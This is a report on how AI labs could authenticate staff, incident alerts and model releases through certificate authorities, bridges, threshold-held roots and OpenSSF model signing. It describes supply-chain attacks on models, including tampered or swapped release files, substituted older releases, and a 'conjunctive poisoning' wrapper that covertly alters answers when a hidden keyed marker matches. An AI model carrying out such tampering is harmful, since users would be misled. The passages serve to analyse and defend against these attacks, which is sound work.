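When employees sign one another's keys, rival labs are connected only through the few people who have met. Each lab knows whom it employs and which files it has released, so it could instead run its own certificate authority (CA) and arrange for other labs to accept its certificates.

### How a lab would certify its staff and releases

A lab would start with a root key that it keeps offline and uses a few times a year. It uses that key to certify two working certificate authorities (CAs), one for staff and one for releases. When an employee joins, the staff CA issues a certificate that binds their work email address to a public key, and the employee keeps the private key on a hardware token. The release CA certifies the key that signs model files. Because the two CAs are separate, an intruder who takes over the staff CA can issue a certificate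 for a fake employee but can't sign a model.

Staff certificates can be very short-lived. If each one lasts 24 hours and the employee's laptop renews it automatically, someone who leaves can pass as staff for at most a day after the lab closes their account, even if nobody revokes the certificate. Short lifetimes also hide departures, because the lab doesn't need to publish revocations that a competitor could count.

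### How one lab accepts another's certificates

In cross-certification, lab A's root signs a certificate for lab B's root key. This lets lab A's staff check lab B's certificates. Lab B has to sign lab A's root key before its own staff can check lab A's certificates.

Suppose Maya, at lab A, receives a signed message from Tess. Maya's computer holds only lab A's root, so her software has to build a trust path from that root to Tess:

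lab A's root → lab B's root → lab B's staff CA → Tess

Maya's software usually starts from Tess's certificate and works back towards lab A's root. According to *FPKI Ecosystem Changes*, a US government page about federal certificates, each certificate contains an address where software can find the certificate of the CA that signed it. The software follows these addresses until it reaches a certificate that lab A's root has signed. It then checks that every signature on the path is valid, that no certificate has expired or been revoked, and that the path obeys the limits lab A wrote into the cross-certificate.

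Name constraints are the most important of these limits. Lab A can permit lab B to certify only names in lab B's own domain. If lab B's CA issues a certificate for Maya's address at lab A, software at lab A will reject it. Under Cooper's internet specification, however, a limit on email addresses applies only to email addresses. A certificate that contains a web domain and no email address would pass, so lab A has to constrain every type of name it relies on. Name constraints also can't stop lab B from certifying a fictitious colleague of Tess.

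Lab A can also limit its trust based on how carefully lab B checks people. Each lab would publish certificate policies, for example one for employees who showed a passport in person and another for contractors with only a company account. In policy mapping, lab A records which of lab B's policies it treats as equivalent to its own. If lab A maps only the employee policy, Maya's software can reject a lab B contractor when she needs to deal with an employee. The mapping compares only written rules, so lab A also needs an audit to check whether lab B follows them.

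Lab A can withdraw by revoking the cross-certificate or letting it expire. Its staff then no longer accept any certificates from lab B, while lab B's internal systems are unaffected. But if lab C still has cross-certificates with both labs, Maya's software may find a longer path to Tess's certificate through lab C. Lab A can prevent this by permitting lab C to certify only its own names, or by limiting how many more CAs may appear on a path.

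### Pairwise links and bridges

If n labs all certify one another directly, they need

n(n − 1)

one-way certificates. Eight labs need 56, and a ninth would add 16 more. The alternative is a bridge authority, a CA that exchanges certificates with each lab and so connects them all. A bridge needs

2n

certificates, which is 16 for eight labs and two more for the ninth. With three labs, both methods need six certificates, so a bridge saves nothing.

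A bridge also saves policy work because each lab maps its policies once, to the bridge's, instead of negotiating with seven competitors. SecurityInfoWatch's *CertiPath Members Gain Trusted Status with U.S. Department of Defense Policy* reports that one industrial bridge compares hundreds of points for each member, so repeating that process with every competitor would be a serious burden.

The labs keep their own roots, and the bridge doesn't issue staff certificates. But a thief with the bridge's private key could certify a false root in lab B's name, and every other lab's software would accept it. Lab A can protect its own name by forbidding the bridge to certify anything in lab A's domain, but it still relies on the bridge to identify lab B's root. With pairwise links, a thief who steals lab C's root key can impersonate only lab C, provided the other labs have set their name constraints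 correctly.

Replacing a bridge's key is also disruptive. *Federal Bridge CA G5 Migration* describes the US government's plan to move its bridge from a 2048-bit key to a 4096-bit one in 2026. The new key would sign new certificates for 11 outside CAs by 4 September. Old and new paths would then both work until the government revoked the old certificates, by 27 November. Any federal application that accepts outside certificates might need an update. The plan also covers how agencies should handle certificates that lead from the bridge back to the government's own root, because software might otherwise find a route that nobody meant it to use ("unintended path building").

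### Bridges in government, aerospace and medicine

The Federal Bridge connects the certificate systems of US agencies with those of outside organisations. The Federal PKI Policy Authority decides who may join, and a separate body issues and revokes the certificates. The authority's *FBCA Cross-Certification Evaluation Framework* (2024) requires a private applicant to find a federal agency that will sponsor it and sign a letter supporting the business case. The applicant must also show that it can bear the financial risk and submit an independent audit. Staff then compare its certificate policy with the bridge's and test its systems before the authority votes and the two sides sign an agreement. The authority may still refuse an applicant that meets every condition. Either side can later end the arrangement without the other's consent.

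The bridge relies on its members to check people's identities to a stated level of assurance. IdenTrust's *About Federal Bridge Cross-Certification* lists five levels, from Rudimentary to High, which also reflect how well the holder protects the private key. Under the bridge's policy of the 2010s, an applicant at the lowest level needed only an email address, while someone at the medium level generally had to show government ID in person. The authority checks that members keep to their policies mainly through annual audits, according to *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information*.

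CertiPath is the closest precedent for AI labs because its members compete. FCW's *Companies build authentication bridge to government agencies* (2006) reported that CertiPath opened on 15 May 2006 as the first bridge outside the federal government. Three suppliers of communications services, ARINC, Exostar and SITA, set it up as a joint venture. Its six charter members were Boeing, Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and the parent company of Airbus. Dark Reading's *Aerospace, Feds Activate PKI Bridge* reported that together they had more than a million employees and 20,000 suppliers. Each company could act as its own certificate authority, and its employees could use a single credential for signed documents and email across the industry and with federal agencies.

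A policy authority governs the bridge. CertiPath's *Federated Trust* calls the authority member-driven, while the PKI Consortium's *Working Groups* page describes it as an advisory group of member organisations. It is unclear from these descriptions whether members could overrule the company that owns the bridge. Rival labs would want to settle this question before joining a similar bridge.

The Dutch defence ministry joined the arrangement in 2011, which connected it to the American contractors and the Federal Bridge. CertiPath was still among the 11 outside CAs due for new certificates in 2026. Twenty years of operation is good evidence that competitors can share a bridge, though it doesn't show how many impostors the bridge has stopped.

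SAFE-BioPharma did not last. Several large drug companies founded it because they needed reliable digital signatures for dealing with regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency (Health IT Answers, *DirectTrust Acquires Assets of SAFE Identity*). The Federal Bridge approved cross-certification with it in February 2008 (Federal PKI Policy Authority, *Entities that are Cross-Certified with the Federal Bridge Certification Authority (FBCA)*). CertiPath and ZEVA bought it in 2019 (CertiPath, *A Step Forward For Digital Identity*, 2019). It was renamed SAFE Identity, and DirectTrust, a nonprofit that works on secure health communication, acquired its assets in 2021 (HIT Consultant, 2021).

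DirectTrust later shut down the bridge. Its *Trust Bundles* page gives as a reason that many of SAFE-BioPharma's original uses no longer required a connection to the federal system. The page refers organisations that had relied on the bridge to the company Trans Sped for help with certificates they could no longer check in the same way.

Demand probably explains the difference between the aerospace and pharmaceutical bridges. Aerospace companies still have to exchange documents with the Pentagon, which accepts certificates from approved outside systems, while drug companies found they could manage without their bridge. An AI bridge would need a similar everyday use, because if labs used it only in emergencies, they might not discover until the first one that many certificates had expired.

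### Roots that several parties hold

A bridge or a shared root is less dangerous if no single person can use its key. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates safely, achieves this by giving different keys different jobs. Thomson Reuters (2026) publishes the status of a TUF system, which on 9 June 2026 had these expiry dates:

| Role | Purpose | Expiry | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
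| Root | Lists the keys for every role and how many must sign | 4 June 2027 | One named person |
| Targets | Lists the files or keys that users should accept | 8 June 2027 | One named person |
| Snapshot | Records which versions of the lists belong together | 18 June 2026 | Online key |
| Timestamp | Points to the latest snapshot | 16 June 2026 | Online key |

In The Update Framework, software has to renew the snapshot and timestamp files every few days, so their signing keys stay on a connected server. An intruder who steals these keys can't add a false file to the targets list, but can hide an update from users for a while, including one that withdraws a stolen key. The root and targets keys can stay offline because people need them only occasionally. To replace the root keys, enough of the old keyholders and enough of the new ones must sign the new list, so users can follow the change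 without installing a new root by hand.

The Update Framework (TUF) lets several parties share control of the root but doesn't require it. In the Thomson Reuters system, one signature is enough to change the root, so someone who stole a single root key could change it.

Sigstore, the free signing service, divides control more widely. Its root authenticates the service's own CA and transparency log. According to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), the project had chosen five keyholders from different companies and regions. They would create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream, and viewers could check the public keys as they appeared online. Any three of the five can approve a change to the root or the targets list. Users' software includes this root by default, though an organisation can set up its own.

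AI labs could use the same design for a shared directory of keys. The keyholders would jointly approve an entry for each lab, which would let that lab list only its own releases. A bridge that issues ordinary certificates needs a different technique, because each certificate carries only one signature. The bridge could keep its key in hardware that works only when three keyholders are present. It could also use threshold signing, in which each keyholder has a share of the key and any three shares can produce one signature without anyone assembling the whole key.

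### What a three-of-five threshold achieves

Suppose a thief has probability p of stealing any given key and the thefts are independent. The thief controls the root after stealing three, four or all five keys, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.05, this is 0.00113 + 0.00003 + 0.0000003, or about 0.0012, so the root is about 43 times safer than a single key.

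Keyholders can also lose their keys. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that fewer than three keys remain is again about 0.0012. Requiring four signatures would cut the risk that enough keys are stolen to 0.00003 but raise the risk of a lockout to about 0.023. Requiring three of five signatures is a reasonable compromise if theft and loss are about equally likely and equally harmful.

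The low figure depends on independence, and keyholders may have more in common than their job titles suggest. If two of them work for the same company, one intruder may be able to take both keys at once. The table keeps each key's ordinary risk at 5%:

| Situation | Chance that the thief controls the root |
|---|---|
| All five thefts independent | 0.0012 |
| Two keys always stolen together | 0.0072 |
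| Three keys always stolen together | 0.05 |
| Independent thefts, plus a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all five | 0.011 |

When one company holds three of the five keys, the root is exactly as vulnerable to theft as a single key. The last row could describe a fault in a token that all five people use, or malicious software that shows them one document and has them sign another. Even a 1% chance of such a fault adds more risk than all the independent thefts together. Using different makes of token and separately built signing software would therefore help more than adding two more keyholders with the same equipment.

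If three keyholders live in one country, its government could use a court order to make them approve a false key or remove a foreign lab, with the same effect as if their keys had been stolen. Three labs could also agree to remove a competitor. Keyholders should therefore come from different countries and employers, and some should come from outside the industry.

### What AI labs share now

No public document from the two main channels between AI labs describes a shared key system. The older channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, model flaws and dangerous capabilities. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they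 receive only for safety and security. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

The Forum says it built "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't explain how a member confirms that a message came from another member. Named contacts and an access-controlled website may be enough for six companies whose security teams know one another.

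So far, the newer channel has only been promised. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls rapid alert systems essential and supports sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between AI companies. The signatories say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. However, they only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and the text doesn't mention keys or any other way to authenticate an alert. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says he expects the declaration to fail without regulators to follow it up.

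The declaration illustrates the need for digital signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's page lists nine countries and nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI. According to Canada's page, the list was still open, which accounts for the extra countries but not for Sakana AI's absence. The Dutch version also calls for urgent results in "verification", a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian version. If each signatory had digitally signed the text, readers could check who had agreed to which version.

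Suppose lab A receives a message, apparently from lab B, warning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in software that both labs use. Lab A may shut down a working service because of a forged warning, or have its model weights stolen because it ignored a real one. Certificates for each lab's incident desk would let lab A check the sender in seconds.

Eight labs don't need a bridge certificate authority to authenticate one incident desk each. Their security chiefs could exchange the eight public keys at a meeting and confirm any change by phone. Cross-certification becomes worthwhile when thousands of employees need to identify one another, or when users want to check releases from many labs.

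### Who should run it

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could start a bridge soonest. It already has a sharing agreement and lawyers who have worked through the antitrust questions, and CertiPath shows that competitors will accept an industry bridge. But the Forum's six participants are all large American companies, and they would decide whether to admit their competitors. If download sites required certificates from the bridge, a small lab that failed to get one could lose its users. The Forum says it is working to include other frontier companies, which would help, but a university group that releases a small model may never qualify as one.

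Small labs also need an affordable way to join. STRAC (2014), a bridge for health care and public safety organisations, set out to obtain federal certification itself so that its members could issue federally trusted credentials without each applying to the Federal Bridge. A university consortium could do the same for small labs, and its members would share the cost of audits.

A government has money, legal powers and decades of experience running a bridge, and it can force members to undergo audits. But the Federal Bridge exists to benefit the US government, which requires applicants to have a federal sponsor and asks them to list any foreign ties. These rules make sense for access to federal systems but would suit a worldwide directory of AI developers poorly. Foreign governments can apply, and the Dutch ministry connected through CertiPath, but a Chinese lab would have little hope of finding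 a federal sponsor. A lab in a dispute with the government, as Anthropic was over military use in early 2026, would also have to worry that officials might withdraw its certificate.

A neutral foundation could spread the keys among labs, universities and civil society groups in several countries, much as Sigstore has done. No lab would control its rivals' certificates, and admission could be open to any developer. But foundations are less independent than they look, because large technology companies fund many of them and all must obey the law where they are based. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed several Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. A nonprofit can also decide that a bridge is no longer worth running, as DirectTrust did.

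A foundation still seems the best choice for release keys, provided it publishes its admission rules, has keyholders in several countries and arranges for a successor in advance. It should admit applicants based only on whether they control the names they claim and protect their keys, not on whether their models are safe or their governments are friendly, because a certificate is not evidence of either.

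The distinction between listing a lab's keys and sending it alerts matters most for Chinese labs. None takes part in the Forum's agreement or appears on either list of Paris Call companies, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the Chinese and US governments, Google and Meta had not signed either. Yet people around the world download models from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, and they too need to recognise forged releases. Other labs might object that admitting a Chinese competitor would give it access to sensitive warnings. They can avoid this by keeping the directory of keys separate from the list of people who receive alerts. Lab A could then confirm that a file or message came from Alibaba without sending Alibaba anything.

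## Signing a model release

Once outsiders can recognise a lab's release key, the lab can use it to sign the models it publishes. A release usually contains the weights (often split into several files), a configuration file, a tokenizer (which converts text into the numbers a model works with), and sometimes templates and scripts. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that covers all of these files with one signature.

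### One signature for many files

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older signing methods suit models badly. If a lab signs the whole release as one package, correcting one line of the configuration means signing and distributing the whole package again. If the lab signs each file separately, anyone can mix files from different versions. For example, if version 2 of a model corrects a dangerous setting in the configuration, an attacker could combine version 2's weights with version 1's configuration, and every signature would still verify.

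OMS avoids both problems by signing a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, writes the manifest and signs it, so one signature covers both the contents of each file and the combination of files. If the lab later changes the configuration, it signs a new manifest, and users can keep the weights they already have. The program can also divide a very large file into pieces and hash them in parallel.

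The lab publishes the signature beside the model in a separate file, called model.sig by default. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, calls this a detached format because the lab can sign the model without modifying or repackaging it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, rejects putting the signature inside the model file because developers would have to adapt a growing number of model formats.

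The signature file has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, a general format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds material needed to check the signature, such as the signer's certificate. Labs can use this bundle format with or without the Sigstore signing service.

To check a release, the user's software verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

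### A release with three files

Suppose lab B publishes a miniature model. Its weights file contains only the word "hello", its configuration file "abc" and its tokenizer file "test". An attacker who controls the download site changes the weights to "Hello", deletes the tokenizer file and adds a chat template containing the word "world". A chat template is a file that formats conversations for the model. The table shows the first eight digits of each SHA-256 hash.

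| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the user's disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 | Altered |
| config.json | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | Unchanged |
| tokenizer.json | 9f86d081 | None | Removed |
| chat_template.jinja | None | 486ea462 | Added |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the attacker has not changed the manifest. The comparison fails, and any one of the three changes would be enough to cause this. Red Hat demonstrates the removal with IBM's Granite model. When someone deletes the model's configuration file, the software reports a signature mismatch. Swapping the names of two files would also make the comparison fail, since each hash would then appear beside the wrong path.

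An added file is the easiest change to miss. CoSAI points out that separate hashes let users check only the files they need, which helps when a download page offers the same weights in several formats. But a user who checks only the files listed in the manifest won't detect an extra one, and some software automatically loads templates or scripts it finds in a model's folder. Partial checking is therefore safe only if the software that runs the model ignores unlisted files. CoSAI suggests that download sites could reject uploads that contain them.

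The comparison can't distinguish harmless changes from malicious ones, so a user who adjusts a configuration setting will see the same failure as a victim of tampering. Liu and Tsai observe that users can't tell from a signature on the original weights which quantized copy to accept.

The attacker could edit the manifest to match the changed files, but lab B's signature would then no longer verify. To get past that check, the attacker would need lab B's signing key or a user who accepts a signature made with someone else's key.

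### Long-lived keys, certificates and logins

OMS lets each lab choose how to sign. The simplest method is a long-lived key pair, which the lab generates once without involving any other organisation. The lab publishes the public key and signs every release with the private one. The signing software can also use a private key held in a hardware device, which makes the key harder to copy. However, a key alone doesn't identify its owner, and a thief can sign releases with a stolen private key for as long as people accept it.

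A company certificate links a signing key to the company's name. Checkers keep only the root certificate of lab B's CA, so the lab can replace its signing key without asking every user to install the new key. A stolen signing key works until its certificate expires or checkers learn that it has been revoked. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, which are signed with the same key they certify. These are little better than bare keys, since anyone can make one in lab B's name, and Red Hat warns that many organisations discourage them.

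Sigstore's "keyless" method does use a key, but only briefly. Suppose Tess, who works at lab B, signs a release with it:

1. Her software opens a login page, and she logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login service returns a token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The software generates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's CA.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds Tess's identity to the temporary key. As Sigstore describes it, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
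4. The software signs the manifest and records the signing in Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log.
5. It stores the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry in the bundle.

A user can verify the release years later, even though Tess's certificate expired soon after she signed, because the log entry shows that she signed while the certificate was valid. Lab B can also use the log to notice signatures that it did not make.

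A lab can have its automated release system sign the model instead of an employee. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the page for the software that implements OMS, lists four supported systems, including GitHub Actions. With GitHub Actions, the identity in the certificate names the organisation, the project and the exact instruction file that ran. This identity suits a lab better than Tess's email address because it ties the release to an agreed procedure and does not change when Tess leaves.

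With the keyless method, the lab doesn't have to guard a signing key for years, but it must guard the account or release system instead. Anyone who takes over Tess's account can sign as Tess. The lab also has to rely on Sigstore and the login service. Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, run all three login services that people can use, and both develop their own models. A rival lab may not want either company to be able to vouch for a false signer.

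A second problem is that when a lab signs an unreleased model, competitors who watch the public log can see that it signed something and when. A lab can avoid both problems by running a private copy of Sigstore, but outsiders then need that copy's settings and public keys, and they lose the protection of a log that anyone can inspect.

Sources disagree about whether keyless verification works without an internet connection. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, says it has to reach Sigstore's public servers, and so recommends keys or company certificates for isolated systems. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists offline verification as a feature of the service. The bundle contains the certificate and the proof of the log entry, so an isolated machine should be able to check them if it already has Sigstore's current public keys.

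### Why the checker must name the signer

In Red Hat's demonstration, the reader downloads IBM's Granite model, signs it with their own account and verifies it successfully, although IBM had no part in the signing. An attacker can do the same with an altered model. The signature will be valid and the files will match the manifest, because the attacker created both the signature and the manifest.

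The useful check is therefore whether lab B signed the release, and the software can perform it only if the user specifies who lab B is. For a keyless signature, the user must enter the signer's identity and the login service that confirmed it. For a bare key, the user supplies the public key. Using the key inside the bundle would be pointless, because an attacker can put their own key there. According to Sigstore's page, signing works with default settings but verification does not, because it has "no sensible defaults".

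CoSAI says users should decide whether they trust the signer's identity before they check the signature. They need to learn the right identity from a source the attacker does not control, not from the page that offers the download. The identity should also be specific, because if a company accepted any signer with a lab B email address, a recruiter at lab B could sign a model release.

Even if the signer's identity is correct, an attacker could delete the signature and hope that the user installs the model anyway. Kliukovkin has proposed adding signature checks to KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, and argues that they should "fail closed", meaning that the model should not start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. The proposal also includes a mode that only displays a warning. Kliukovkin says this mode provides no protection and intends it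 as a temporary step for existing systems. Failing closed lets an attacker who controls the storage stop a service from starting, but this is usually better than running the attacker's model.

The attacker could also substitute something lab B did sign, such as a different model or an older release, perhaps one with a known flaw. It would pass because it has lab B's signature and an intact manifest. To address this, Kliukovkin's proposal requires the user to name the expected model and, where possible, its version. Users can also record the hash of the exact manifest they want and refuse all others, which is stricter but means updating the record for every new release. Users can't tell from either method whether a newer version exists, and Kliukovkin treats that as an open question.

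### The cost of checking very large models

To hash a model, a computer has to read every byte of it. Kliukovkin measured hashing performance on a 140 GB file, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16-bit precision.

| Method | Time for 140 GB | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 37 minutes | – |
| Hash during the download | 37 minutes | Less than 0.1% |
| Hash after the download | 57 minutes | 53% |

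Hashing afterwards was slow because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. It read at about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit of about 131 MB per second, so a faster hash function would hardly have helped. For a 14 GB file, the second reading added only 7%.

These figures come from one rented server with a fairly slow disk, and a faster disk would shorten the second reading. They cover only the hashing. Kliukovkin did not measure signature verification, which adds a delay that does not grow with the model's size. Still, the result suggests that the time it takes is a poor reason to skip verification when a model is first downloaded, provided the download software hashes the data as it arrives.

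Keeping the overhead low is harder when a model is checked repeatedly. CoSAI recommends verifying a model again just before loading it, because someone may have altered it on the user's disk. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) cite a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's models. They want systems to check a model every time it loads, and they run the check on the same graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model.

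A standard SHA-256 calculation works through a file in order because each step needs the previous step's result. It therefore can't take advantage of a GPU's ability to do thousands of calculations at once. Sentry instead divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes them simultaneously and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up 8.6 GB, so it requires about a million blocks and 20 rounds of combining.

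Software often scatters a model's layers across GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi first tried copying them into one continuous area, which needed another 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. Hashing the layers in place needed only 54 MB extra and was usually faster. Sentry then signs the hash in about 9 milliseconds.

The paper's headline result, that Sentry hashes models up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor, is for SHA3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which many signing tools use, Sentry was at most 30 times as fast on the main test machine and about 52 times as fast on an A100, a more powerful data-centre GPU. The gain is smaller because modern processors have special instructions that speed up SHA-256. Hashing GPT2-XL on the processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, which is tolerable once but annoying at every restart.

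An ordinary OMS signature is not enough to verify a model with Sentry, because Sentry's combined hash differs from the standard SHA-256 hash of the same file. The lab would have to sign Sentry's hash as well. Sentry also hashes only the weights in GPU memory, so the user would have to check the configuration and templates separately.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar system for Intel GPUs. They say it cuts verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they support this with hardware limits rather than benchmark times. Their figures for ordinary processors are inconsistent. They say SHA-256 takes several minutes for 100 GB, yet they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The "seconds" claim is plausible for the GPU, since the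 connection speed they quote, 32 GB per second, would deliver 100 GB in about three seconds, but it cannot hold if the model is read from a disk like Kliukovkin's.

Spoczynski and Melara's second reason for using the GPU is that an attacker with access to the machine can alter a model after the main processor checks it and before it reaches the GPU. Checking the model where it runs removes that gap. Their sample code reopens it by reading the file once to hash it and again to load it. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads would get an unchecked model onto the machine, so safe software has to load the same copy that it hashed.

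### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the best-documented signer. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It calls itself the first major model hub to do so. Signed models carry a badge on the website, and users can verify them with NVIDIA's certificate.

The signature shows that NVIDIA published a file, but not always who made the model. For example, NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature on that copy would be NVIDIA's, so a user who wants proof that it matches Meta's release needs a signature from Meta or has to rely on NVIDIA.

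NVIDIA signs each model just before publication. CoSAI advises developers to also sign at the end of training, because a dishonest insider could alter the model between then and publication.

To verify a model, the user installs the signing software, downloads the model and its signature with separate commands, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs the check. NVIDIA also advises users to confirm the hash of the signing software, in case they have installed an imitation. But its instructions have users download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check would still succeed. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice the change.

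Other large companies have helped to develop model signing. Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, among others, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical committee. However, a company can support a standard without signing its own releases. To find out whether OpenAI, Google, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral has signed a particular model, a user has to look for a signature file with the release and check whether the lab has stated which identity or key should have signed it. A hash on the download page or a verified account name does not replace either one.

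Progress on automatic checking has been slower. In 2023 Google said it was working to have machine-learning frameworks sign models when saving them and verify them when loading them, and to have model hubs put badges on signed models. NVIDIA's catalogue now has the badges. When version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that public model hubs did not indicate whether an upload matched what its developer had trained. The October 2025 version of the software was still labelled "alpha", a term for early releases.

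In July 2026 Kliukovkin reported that checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". KServe normally fetches a model from storage each time it starts and runs it without checking the signature. Red Hat distributes an add-on that verifies models before they start, but only those an administrator has marked. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into KServe's download program, and the project's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

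Signing is further along for ordinary software than for AI models. Sigstore's list of adopters includes Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, three of the main services from which programmers download code. Their adoption shows that signing can work at a large scale, but not how many downloaders check the signatures.

### When a lab signs only the weights

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that signing only the weights is not enough, even though they are the largest and most valuable part of a release. A model usually runs inside a wrapper, a script that turns the user's question into a prompt and may edit the answer before the user sees it. The wrapper takes its settings from a metadata file. Somebody who changes these two files can alter what users read without changing the weights.

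In one scenario, a malicious developer takes a genuine model, modifies its wrapper and metadata, and uploads all three to a public site. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. The metadata contains a hash of the marker, made with a secret key, and a hash of the wrapper's text. When the model answers a question, the wrapper recomputes both hashes and changes the answer only if both match. The attack is "conjunctive" because it needs both files, and a reviewer who inspects only one is less likely to notice anything wrong.

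Arif and colleagues tested harmless changes, such as adding a banner to each answer, on 15 models. In the main tests, on five of them, the change appeared in 91–100% of answers. The attack also worked on GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights are not public, because the wrapper edits the answer after the model produces it. Accuracy tests would not reliably expose the attack. Scores moved by less than two percentage points on six of seven benchmarks, and on the seventh, image captions, the score returned to its original level once the researchers removed the added text.

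They then tested a setup in which Sigstore signatures covered the model but not the wrapper or metadata. The change still appeared in 75–82% of answers. It is unclear why the rate fell, because signing untouched weights should not affect the wrapper. They attribute rates below 100% to differences in how programs format, read or filter answers. The drop is therefore weak evidence that signing the weights gives partial protection against this attack.

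The wrapper needs the secret key when it runs, so the attacker must also get that key into the victim's settings. A simpler wrapper could change every answer without a key, but a reviewer would spot it more easily. Signing only the weights would not stop either wrapper.

Signing the whole bundle stops it, as Arif and colleagues acknowledge. If the lab's manifest lists the wrapper and metadata, any change to them makes verification fail. By default, OMS software hashes nearly everything in the model's folder, leaving out Git's version-control files, so a lab gets this protection unless it chooses to sign less.

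The protection still depends on the user checking that the signer is the lab, because the malicious developer can sign the entire altered bundle under their own identity. It also covers only files that the lab supplied. Many users combine a lab's weights with a wrapper from another project, and that project has to sign its own files. Arif and colleagues propose a further check that compares the wrapper with a trusted hash while the model is in use and blocks it if they don't match. This would catch changes made after installation, but only if the trusted hash came from a clean copy of the wrapper.

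## Finding a lab's real account and key

A signature on a release is useful only if the user knows which key belongs to the lab. Name binding is the connection between the name a user has in mind, such as "OpenAI", and the account or key that OpenAI controls. Signing software can't supply this connection, because it checks the signature against whatever identity the user enters. An attacker who can't forge a lab's signature may try to send users to the wrong account instead.

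### Accounts, badges, domains and keys

Hugging Face, the largest public store of open models, identifies each model by an account name followed by a model name. Two accounts can't have the same name at once, and whoever registers a name first gets it. In abdusahmbzuai's forum thread *Organization Verification*, a user complained that strangers had registered the user's organisation and copied its logos. A Hugging Face employee replied that anyone can create an organisation under any name, and suggested opening an account with a slightly different name, asking the name's current owner to hand it over, or sending a legal complaint. A real lab can therefore end up with the less obvious name.

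People inside the lab can also move its models to another organisation. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, this requires administrator rights in the first organisation and at least write access in the second, so hijacking one administrator's account could be enough to move a model.

A verified badge is the host's own statement about an account, and only the host can grant or withdraw it. According to the same employee, Hugging Face staff check each organisation by hand. To get GitHub's badge, an organisation has to prove that it owns a web domain, as described in GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* points out that people easily overlook a missing Hugging Face badge, and that a program that downloads a model by name can't tell whether the account has one.

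Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the site also marks a change to a repository "Verified" if its signature matches a key on the user's account, much as GitHub does. An impostor can therefore get this mark too. Outsiders may also struggle to repeat the check themselves. In an older forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, Hugging Face staff said the site had no public page for fetching a user's key.

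Domains are easier to check than account names, because users can often find a lab's domain in papers, contracts and old emails. But a lab rents its domain from a registrar, and anyone who gets into the lab's registrar account can redirect the domain. The domain can also affect who controls the model account. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* says that once an organisation enters its domain, any user with a matching email address can join. A lab that turns this on should check what new members can change, since one stolen mailbox might let an attacker in.

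A key has no reliable name attached, since anyone can generate one and label it "OpenAI".

### The fake OpenAI repository

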